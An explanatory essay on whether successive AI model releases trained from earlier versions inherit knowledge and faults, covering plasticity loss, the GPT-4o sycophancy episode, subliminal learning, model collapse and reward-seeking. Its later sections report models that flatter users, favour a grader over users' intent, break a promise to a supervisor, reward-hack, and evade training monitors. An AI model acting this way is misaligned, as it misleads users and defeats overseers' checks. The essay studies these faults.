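Training on old text helped with NumPy and hurt with PyTorch, which changes faster. This resembles the wet-and-dry model, in which the best fidelity of inheritance rises with persistence. But the lineage that did best on PyTorch inherited its weights and trained only on new text. Retrained models did worse because their training included text from before PyTorch existed. Fast change is therefore a clearer reason to avoid old data than to avoid old weights. The same lineage also did slightly better than the retrained models on Wikipedia facts that had changed.

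These changes mostly go in one direction. A library that adds functions does not usually remove them a month later, nor does an office that passes to a new holder usually return to the previous one within that time. Inherited learning did the most harm in simulations where conditions kept reversing, so the web results do not contradict those simulations.

Learning new facts can also make a model lose unrelated old ones. Öncel and colleagues counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong across 191 combinations of model, test and training settings. For each additional answer they corrected, the models lost about 0.6 that they had previously got right. OLMo2-7B, the model that improved most, corrected 25 percent of its answers to true-or-false questions about later events and changed 13 percent from right to wrong. Some of this is probably noise, since a model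 that gives true and false nearly equal probability can switch its answer after a tiny change in its weights. Losing an old fact while learning an unrelated one is interference, which can happen even when the two facts are compatible.

### Cues in the prompt and in the design

When the context shows which conditions hold, training onward from the deployed version should again work better. A lineage could then keep both old and new responses and use the one that fits the context, as the robots with a direction sensor did. For a language model, the context might be a date, the name of the user's organization or an instruction.

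Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, showed that old and new responses can coexist in one set of weights. They collected 8,746 cases in which one person succeeded another in a position, such as head of government or chief executive, and tested four base models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion weights. In 4 to 10 percent of the cases in which the newer fact was recoverable, a model named the former holder by default but could name the current one when asked about a particular date. Adding a date to the start of the question recovered the newer answer in 61 to 81 percent of these conflicts.

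The recovery rate covers only facts the model still contained, so it cannot show how often further training erases a fact completely. Hossain and colleagues also tried to predict from a model's internal activity whether a question involved a conflict, but did little better than chance. The cue therefore has to come from the user or the developer. The tests show that a cue can select between stored answers. Because they all used finished models, they do not show whether cues help a lineage adapt to the next change.

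A cue can also change one behaviour without changing a related one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares the year a model gives when asked directly with the year implied by its verb tenses. Writing about 2025 in the future tense, for example, implies that the current year is earlier than 2025. Giving a different year in the prompt changed the stated year as intended in 94.6 percent of trials, but the implied year in only 1.7 percent. A developer who checked only the direct answer would think the cue had worked. Fine-tuning on text with shifted years moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight models.

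Developers can instead build the cue into the model's design. *TiMoE* (2025) proposes a language model made of several networks, each trained on text from a different period. The model switches off any network trained on text from after the date of the question. An update adds a network for the new period without retraining the others, much as a bacterium adds a CRISPR spacer next to its older ones. Each version inherits what earlier versions learned without overwriting it, but the model grows with every update.

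No one has yet tested in language models whether cues also make continued training work when successive changes conflict. Li and colleagues list adding dates to training documents as future work. A full test would train lineages with and without such labels through a series of reversals, then compare both with models restarted from the same early checkpoint.

### Whether long training makes new learning harder

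The simulations also predict that a lineage which always starts from its latest solution may gradually lose the ability to learn a different one. Machine-learning researchers call a network's declining ability to learn *loss of plasticity*, and have reported it for more than two decades. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it already knew. Ash and Adams (2020) studied networks that resumed training from earlier weights instead of starting afresh. Dohare and colleagues (2024) showed that plasticity loss tends to follow long training on changing tasks, and that it sets in earlier in smaller networks. Their experiments on this point used simple image tasks, so they don't show whether language models have the same problem.

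Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. Each model went through up to 48 cycles of training on eight languages in turn, starting with English and then Chinese, with 5 billion tokens per language. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its predictions improved, and discarded the copy. Because the original model never trained on Vietnamese, each test measured how well it could learn something new.

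Experience helped at first. Training on the other languages improved the largest model's performance on the Vietnamese test by more than 1.5 percent. Eventually the trend reversed in every model. The two smallest got worse from the first cycle onward, and the model with 83 million weights after the seventh. The decline began after roughly

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.827

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where *P* is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size thus delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula puts its start at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and at 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The second figure extrapolates to a model 22 times larger than any in the experiment.

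Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the eight languages were mixed throughout training, so the loss does not require changing conditions. The model with 27 million weights fell below its first Vietnamese result after 475 billion tokens of mixed training, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated.

If long training reduces plasticity even under constant conditions, a checkpoint from before deployment may already have lost some, which weakens the case for restarting from it. According to Öncel and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B was originally trained on about 15 trillion tokens, well past the point at which the formula predicts a decline for a model of that size. In their experiments, models with more original training per weight mostly gained less from an update, but the six models were too few to rule out chance and also differed in design and data.

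The amount of training added during deployment depends on the pace of updates. At 2.9 billion tokens a month, the rate in Li and colleagues' larger runs, a lineage would take 28 years to add a trillion tokens. With an update of 2 billion tokens every five hours, it would take 104 days. It is not known whether a token of user feedback reduces plasticity as much as a token of web text.

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured how a parent's training affects what further training can achieve. In more than 450 runs, with models of 15 million to 1 billion weights, they trained each model on *D*₁ tokens of general web text and then on *D*₂ tokens in a second stage. The second stage used code or mathematics, or continued on web text after they had enlarged the model. The final loss, a measure of prediction error, closely followed

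*L* = *A* × *D*₁^(−*α*₁) × *D*₂^(−*α*₂ + *α*₃ log *D*₁) + *E*,

where *E* is the error that no amount of training removes and the other letters are positive constants. A longer first stage gives a better start, but each further token then achieves less, because the exponent of *D*₂ moves towards zero as *D*₁ grows. Suppose a longer first stage moves that exponent from −0.10 to −0.08. Multiplying the second stage by ten would then remove 17 percent of the avoidable error instead of 21 percent.

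Starting over can therefore produce a better model in the long run. A model enlarged from 0.5 billion to 1 billion weights did better at first than a new model of the larger size, but the new model overtook it with enough training. The formula also predicts that, after a very long second stage, models that had less training in the first stage should perform better. Liew and Kato could not confirm this because random differences between runs were too large.

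### When fine-tuning does more damage

A parent that was trained for longer can also lose more of its existing ability while it learns. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion weights, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of training. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3 percent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on a test of following instructions, and about 2 percent lower on science questions. The same procedure produced no such decline in a model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

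To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained smaller models, with 15 million to 90 million weights, and added random noise of a fixed size to them. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. More training improves the base model but also makes it more fragile, and beyond some point the added fragility outweighs the improvement. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the damage but may leave the model worse at the new task.

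Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, describe overtrained models as fragile, meaning more prone both to learn new things and to forget old ones. This is almost the opposite of the rigidity in the Vietnamese tests. They fine-tuned four models with 1 billion weights and found that a higher learning rate caused more forgetting even when the models learned the new task equally well. They trace the fragility to the common practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of the original training. This leaves the weights at a point where error rises steeply in some directions, so a later change of a given size does more harm.

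If they are right, part of the problem comes from how developers train the parent, not from how much it has learned. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments that include models with 1 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens. But the learning rate cannot be the whole cause, because longer first stages still reduced the benefit of further training even when Liew and Kato continued from checkpoints saved before the rate had fallen.

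In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), overtraining harmed OLMo-1B less when fine-tuning shifted gradually from the old objective to the new one, or when it included some of the original text throughout. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) examines another option, penalizing large weights more strongly during the original training. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, this makes later learning easier but leaves the parent somewhat worse at predicting text. A developer who expects many further releases might accept this trade-off.

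Most of these studies vary the length of the original training and then add one further stage. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) comes closer to a series of releases by fine-tuning a model on mathematics problems, then programming, then general questions. It compares the later stages with fine-tuning the base model directly on the same tasks. Measured by training loss, plasticity declined only slightly. The models differed more in how widely they spread probability over possible next tokens, which suggests that inherited training can alter learning before the effect appears in training loss, the usual measure.

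Three stages are very few compared with the versions of a product that can change several times a day. To properly test the prediction about relearning, researchers would have to train every tenth or hundredth release of a lineage, along with its pre-deployment checkpoint, on an unfamiliar task with equal data and computing power. They could then see whether successive releases fall further behind the checkpoint.

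## Whether faults acquired in deployment pass to later AI models

A lineage of models that continues training from deployed versions inherits their faults as well as their knowledge. If it copies faults faithfully and removes them slowly, the formula for inherited load predicts that they will accumulate. Suppose each version adds the same number of new faults and passes on 95 percent of its total. New versions will eventually start with 19 times as many faults as one version adds. If each version passes on only half, new versions will start with no more faults than one version adds. At 95 percent, the load reaches half its final level after 14 releases, or about three days at Cursor's pace of one release every five hours.

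When each model starts from a copy of its predecessor's weights, the share of faults acquired in deployment that passes to the next model depends mostly on which ones later training happens to correct and which ones the developer deliberately removes.

### Faults that raise the score

A fault here is any change a model acquires through training or use that its developer would not want in the next version. Unlike a broken wing, such a fault may improve the model's results on the measure used to select which behaviours are kept.

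*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that run many instances of the same model, carry the rewarded ones into the next round and drop the rest. In a sandbox, an isolated environment for training or testing, an automatic scorer may check only whether an instance completed its task. An instance that broke a rule to finish would then score as high as one that finished honestly. If breaking the rule makes finishing easier, rule-breakers will become more common.

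This changes the earlier result that selection limits inherited damage. In that example, each individual acquired one injury per life on average and passed on 5/6 of its injuries. If each fault instead *raises* the chance of being selected by a share *a*, the average number of inherited faults settles at

*rd*/(1 − *r*(1 + *a*)),

where *r* is the share passed on and *d* is the number of new faults per life.

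| Effect of each fault on the chance of selection | Average number of inherited faults |
|---|---|
| Lowers it by 10 percent | 3.3 |
| None | 5 |
| Raises it by 10 percent | 10 |
| Raises it by 20 percent or more | No limit |

At 20 percent, selection multiplies the average number of faults by 1.2 and transmission multiplies it by 5/6. These effects cancel out, so each generation's new faults add to the total. The calculation assumes many competing variants. Developers usually compare only a few candidate versions, but reinforcement learning compares many attempts while training each version, and selection can favour faults there too.

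### The sycophancy update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are often informative but can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

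The tests before release did not stop the update. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. Selection therefore favoured the fault twice, in training and in OpenAI's decision to release the update. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement on the episode, attributes the fault to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

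OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and changed the model's system prompt on the night of the 27th. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode is good evidence that user feedback can create a fault that a developer's checks miss, but it doesn't show that later models inherit such faults, because OpenAI returned to the earlier version within days.

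A fault of this kind could still reach later versions through training data. OpenAI describes its usual method as starting from a pre-trained base model, fine-tuning it on good responses written by people or by existing models, and then applying reinforcement learning. Returning to the base model discards whatever the last version's weights acquired during those later stages, much as a germline barrier keeps acquired characters from being inherited. But the same fault can return through the data if the old version wrote some of the new examples, or if its users' ratings still shape the reward.

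### A quirk that spread across GPT-5 models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless fault through several releases. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175 percent more often, and "gremlin" 52 percent more often. Mentions of such creatures rose further with GPT-5.4 and again with GPT-5.5.

Most mentions of goblins were in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. These made up 2.5 percent of all responses but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions, so a Nerdy response averaged about 78 times as many as other responses. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not, and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

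OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy instructions, but as training went on, mentions of goblins grew by almost the same proportion without those instructions. The instructions were available as a cue throughout training, yet they did not confine the habit to the setting where it was rewarded. The robots that learned to follow a direction sensor had a reason to behave differently when the cue changed, because going in the wrong direction lowered their fitness. The model may not have been penalized for mentioning goblins in ordinary answers.

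OpenAI also describes how a habit can pass from one model to another. Training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain a particular word, and the model starts using the word more often. If developers then fine-tune on the model's answers, they teach the habit again. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

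OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, but it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had, even compared with only the answers GPT-5.4 gave without the personality. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. It added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its coding tool. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words.

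This is the best evidence here that a fault can build up in commercial models, because the habit grew over three releases, but it is still ambiguous. GPT-5.5 could have picked up the habit from older models through its fine-tuning data, but OpenAI did not measure how much of the habit came that way. The habit could also have grown because training rewarded it anew in each model, especially if later models had more of that training. And it began with a reward that OpenAI designed for a product feature, not with anything the model learned from its users.

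### Traits passed through unrelated data

Filtering out creature words removes the visible form of the habit, but data can also transmit a trait without any reference to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this *subliminal learning*. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes their method, they instructed a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, then had it write unrelated text, such as continuations of number sequences. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student sometimes acquired the obsession. It might name the cat as its favourite animal when asked, or begin other answers with "Purrfect!"

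The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Cloud and colleagues also found it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) then produced it in another open model, Gemma-3-4B-it.

Cloud and colleagues found that transmission generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher differs from the student by a small change in weights, *d*, and let *J* be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in output. On any set of inputs, the two models' outputs then differ by *Jd*. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

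*η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*,

where *η* is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and *d* is *η*|*Jd*|², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on number sequences therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, and the changed weights may also affect what the student writes about cats. If the two models started from unrelated weights, *d* is not small and the calculation does not apply.

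Models in the same lineage often share a starting point, which is the condition under which this kind of transmission works. But the calculation gives only the direction of the change, which may be too small to alter behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If so, the risk may be lower for developers who adjust all of a model's weights, as Cursor does with Composer. The experiments also cover only one step from teacher to student. Researchers would have to let each student teach the next to see whether the trait strengthens, holds steady or fades.

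### Degradation from model-generated text

Studies of chains of models have mostly looked for a general loss of quality. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a series of small language models, each on text written by the one before. Rare patterns disappeared first, and by the ninth generation some of the text had become nonsense, a decline they named *model collapse*. The decline was much smaller when a tenth of the original human data stayed in the training set.

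Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that collapse occurred when each generation's text replaced the previous data, but not when new text accumulated alongside the original. In their analysis of linear regression, error grew in proportion to the number of generations when data was replaced and stayed below a fixed limit when it accumulated.

A simpler case gives the same limit. Suppose each model has to learn one number, such as the average length of a sentence in human writing, and that learning it from one batch of text adds a random error with a variance of 1. If each model learns only from its predecessor's text, the errors add up, and the variance after *k* generations is *k*. If each model learns from all the text so far, the newest batch is only 1/*k* of the data, so it adds a variance of only 1/*k*². The total is

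1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

Keeping the original data works less well against a fault that always goes in the same direction. Suppose each model also writes sentences that are longer by *b* than those it learned from, perhaps because training rewards long answers. The table gives the error after 100 generations, the first of which learned only from human text.

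| Each new model learns from | Variance of the random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Its predecessor's text only | 100 | 99*b* |
| All text so far, including the original | 1.6 | 4.2*b* |
| One-tenth new human text, nine-tenths its predecessor's | 5.3 | 9*b* |

When all the text accumulates, the random error has almost stopped growing after 1,000 generations, but the systematic error has reached 6.5*b* and is still growing. Only a constant share of new human text limits the systematic error. The limit is 9*b*, the same value the inherited-load formula gives for a lineage that passes on nine-tenths of its damage. Data that protect a lineage against collapse may therefore not protect it against a habit that training keeps rewarding.

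In a regression analysis, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) found that models eventually stop improving with more data if a fixed share of that data is synthetic, even a share as small as one example in a thousand. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, since an error can stay below a limit without disappearing.

Shumailov and colleagues' experiment shows more clearly than the other work that faults can accumulate over many generations. Its conditions were harsher than those of a commercial series of models, because developers can add new human text, discard bad outputs and test each version before building on it. Selecting outputs can remove nonsense, but selecting them with a flawed reward adds to the systematic error.

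### Reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning may also strengthen a more general fault. A model trained with an automatic *grader*, which scores its outputs, can learn to do what it believes the grader rewards instead of what its users or developers intended. This *reward-seeking* is hard to detect because the model behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models give more weight to a grader or to users by changing what the models believed each preferred. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes code in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model gives more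 weight to the grader. Other versions of the test replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or European law.

They first tried the method on models trained to please a particular authority. It usually identified that authority, although models trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of coding tasks. They then applied it to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 kinds of coding task, later checkpoints favoured the grader more strongly. Choices between the other authorities changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

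The difference was larger in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards completing the task | Broke it when they described a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only under those conditions would have concluded that training had improved it.

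Other results are less clear. The rise was pronounced in two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed in the other two. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints mentioned the grader in their written reasoning about equally often, in 30 to 32 percent of cases. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on a different model, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has the same effect.

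Training that rewards cheating strengthened the tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that others had trained to *reward-hack*, meaning to score well without doing the task as intended. For one style of code, the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5, the model family on which Cursor built Composer 2, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

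### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training on many kinds of task might remove a fault that helps in only a few of them, but it could make reward-seeking more common, because seeking reward can help wherever there is a grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

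An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. On each attempt at a task, the simulated learner either reasons about the reward or uses a skill specific to that task. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others.

Suppose that practising a general strategy in one environment improves it a tenth as much in every other environment, while a specific skill improves only where the learner practises it. With a single environment, both improve at the same rate. If the same amount of training is spread evenly over 101 environments, the specific skill improves in each one at 1/101 of its former rate. The general strategy improves at (1 + 100 × 0.1)/101, or 11/101, of its former rate, which is 11 times as fast as the specific skill.

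In the toy model, training on enough varied environments can make up for even a very low initial chance of reasoning about reward. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as specific skills do. *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that improving one approach never helps the other. It also leaves out the difficulty of learning a skill. A reader pointed out that this difficulty would favour reward-seeking if one general strategy replaced many specific ones, but would count against it if reward-seeking worked only on top of those specific skills.

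If the prediction is right, a general-purpose assistant that learns from feedback on thousands of kinds of work is more at risk than a model that only completes code. But neither the o3 measurements nor the toy model tracks successive released versions. The four checkpoints come from one training run, so they are more like stages in one life than like generations. A successor that started from the last checkpoint would presumably inherit that checkpoint's tendency to follow the grader, which further training could strengthen or weaken.

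### Removing a fault before it is passed on

Penalizing a fault does not always remove it. If a monitor penalizes the reward hacks it finds during training, the hacks it misses become relatively more successful. The model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used a monitor to detect hacks and directed what the model learned from them into a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. Deleting these parameters could prevent even kinds of hack that the monitor had missed, while the model still learned its intended task. This method is close to the filter that Dawkins thought selective inheritance would need. So far it has worked only in small models with simple monitors.

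Deleting parameters does not help if the fault comes from the training procedure, which developers also carry over from one model to the next. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models lineages in which training recipes are inherited and compete. Recipes that produce higher-scoring models become more common, but the paper notes that post-training may improve a substitute measure while making the model worse at its job. The reward that favoured goblins was part of a recipe, so a new model trained with it from untouched weights could have developed the habit again.

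### Telling accumulation from repetition

A fault that appears in several successive models may have passed from each to the next, or the same cause may have produced it separately in each one. Suppose the cause adds 1 unit of the fault to every model. The table shows the total fault in three successive models and in a fourth, for which the developer has removed the cause but not any inherited fault.

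| Share passed on | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4, without the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.9 |
| Nine-tenths | 1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

A rise over the first three versions suggests inheritance only if the cause stayed equally strong, which nobody has established for the goblin habit. The fourth version is more informative because any fault that remains must have been inherited. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, which was a sensible way to end the habit, but a decline in creature words in later models would not show how much of the habit each model inherited.

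No study described here shows a fault that began in deployment growing over several releases of a commercial model. An experiment could test for this by introducing a harmless habit through user feedback in one version, then removing that feedback and training ten further versions in each of three lineages. In the first lineage, each version would start from the previous one's weights. In the second, each would start from the original checkpoint but train on the previous version's outputs. The third would use neither the previous version's weights nor its outputs, to show how often the habit arises without inheritance. The first two would then show how much of the habit passes through weights and through data, respectively.
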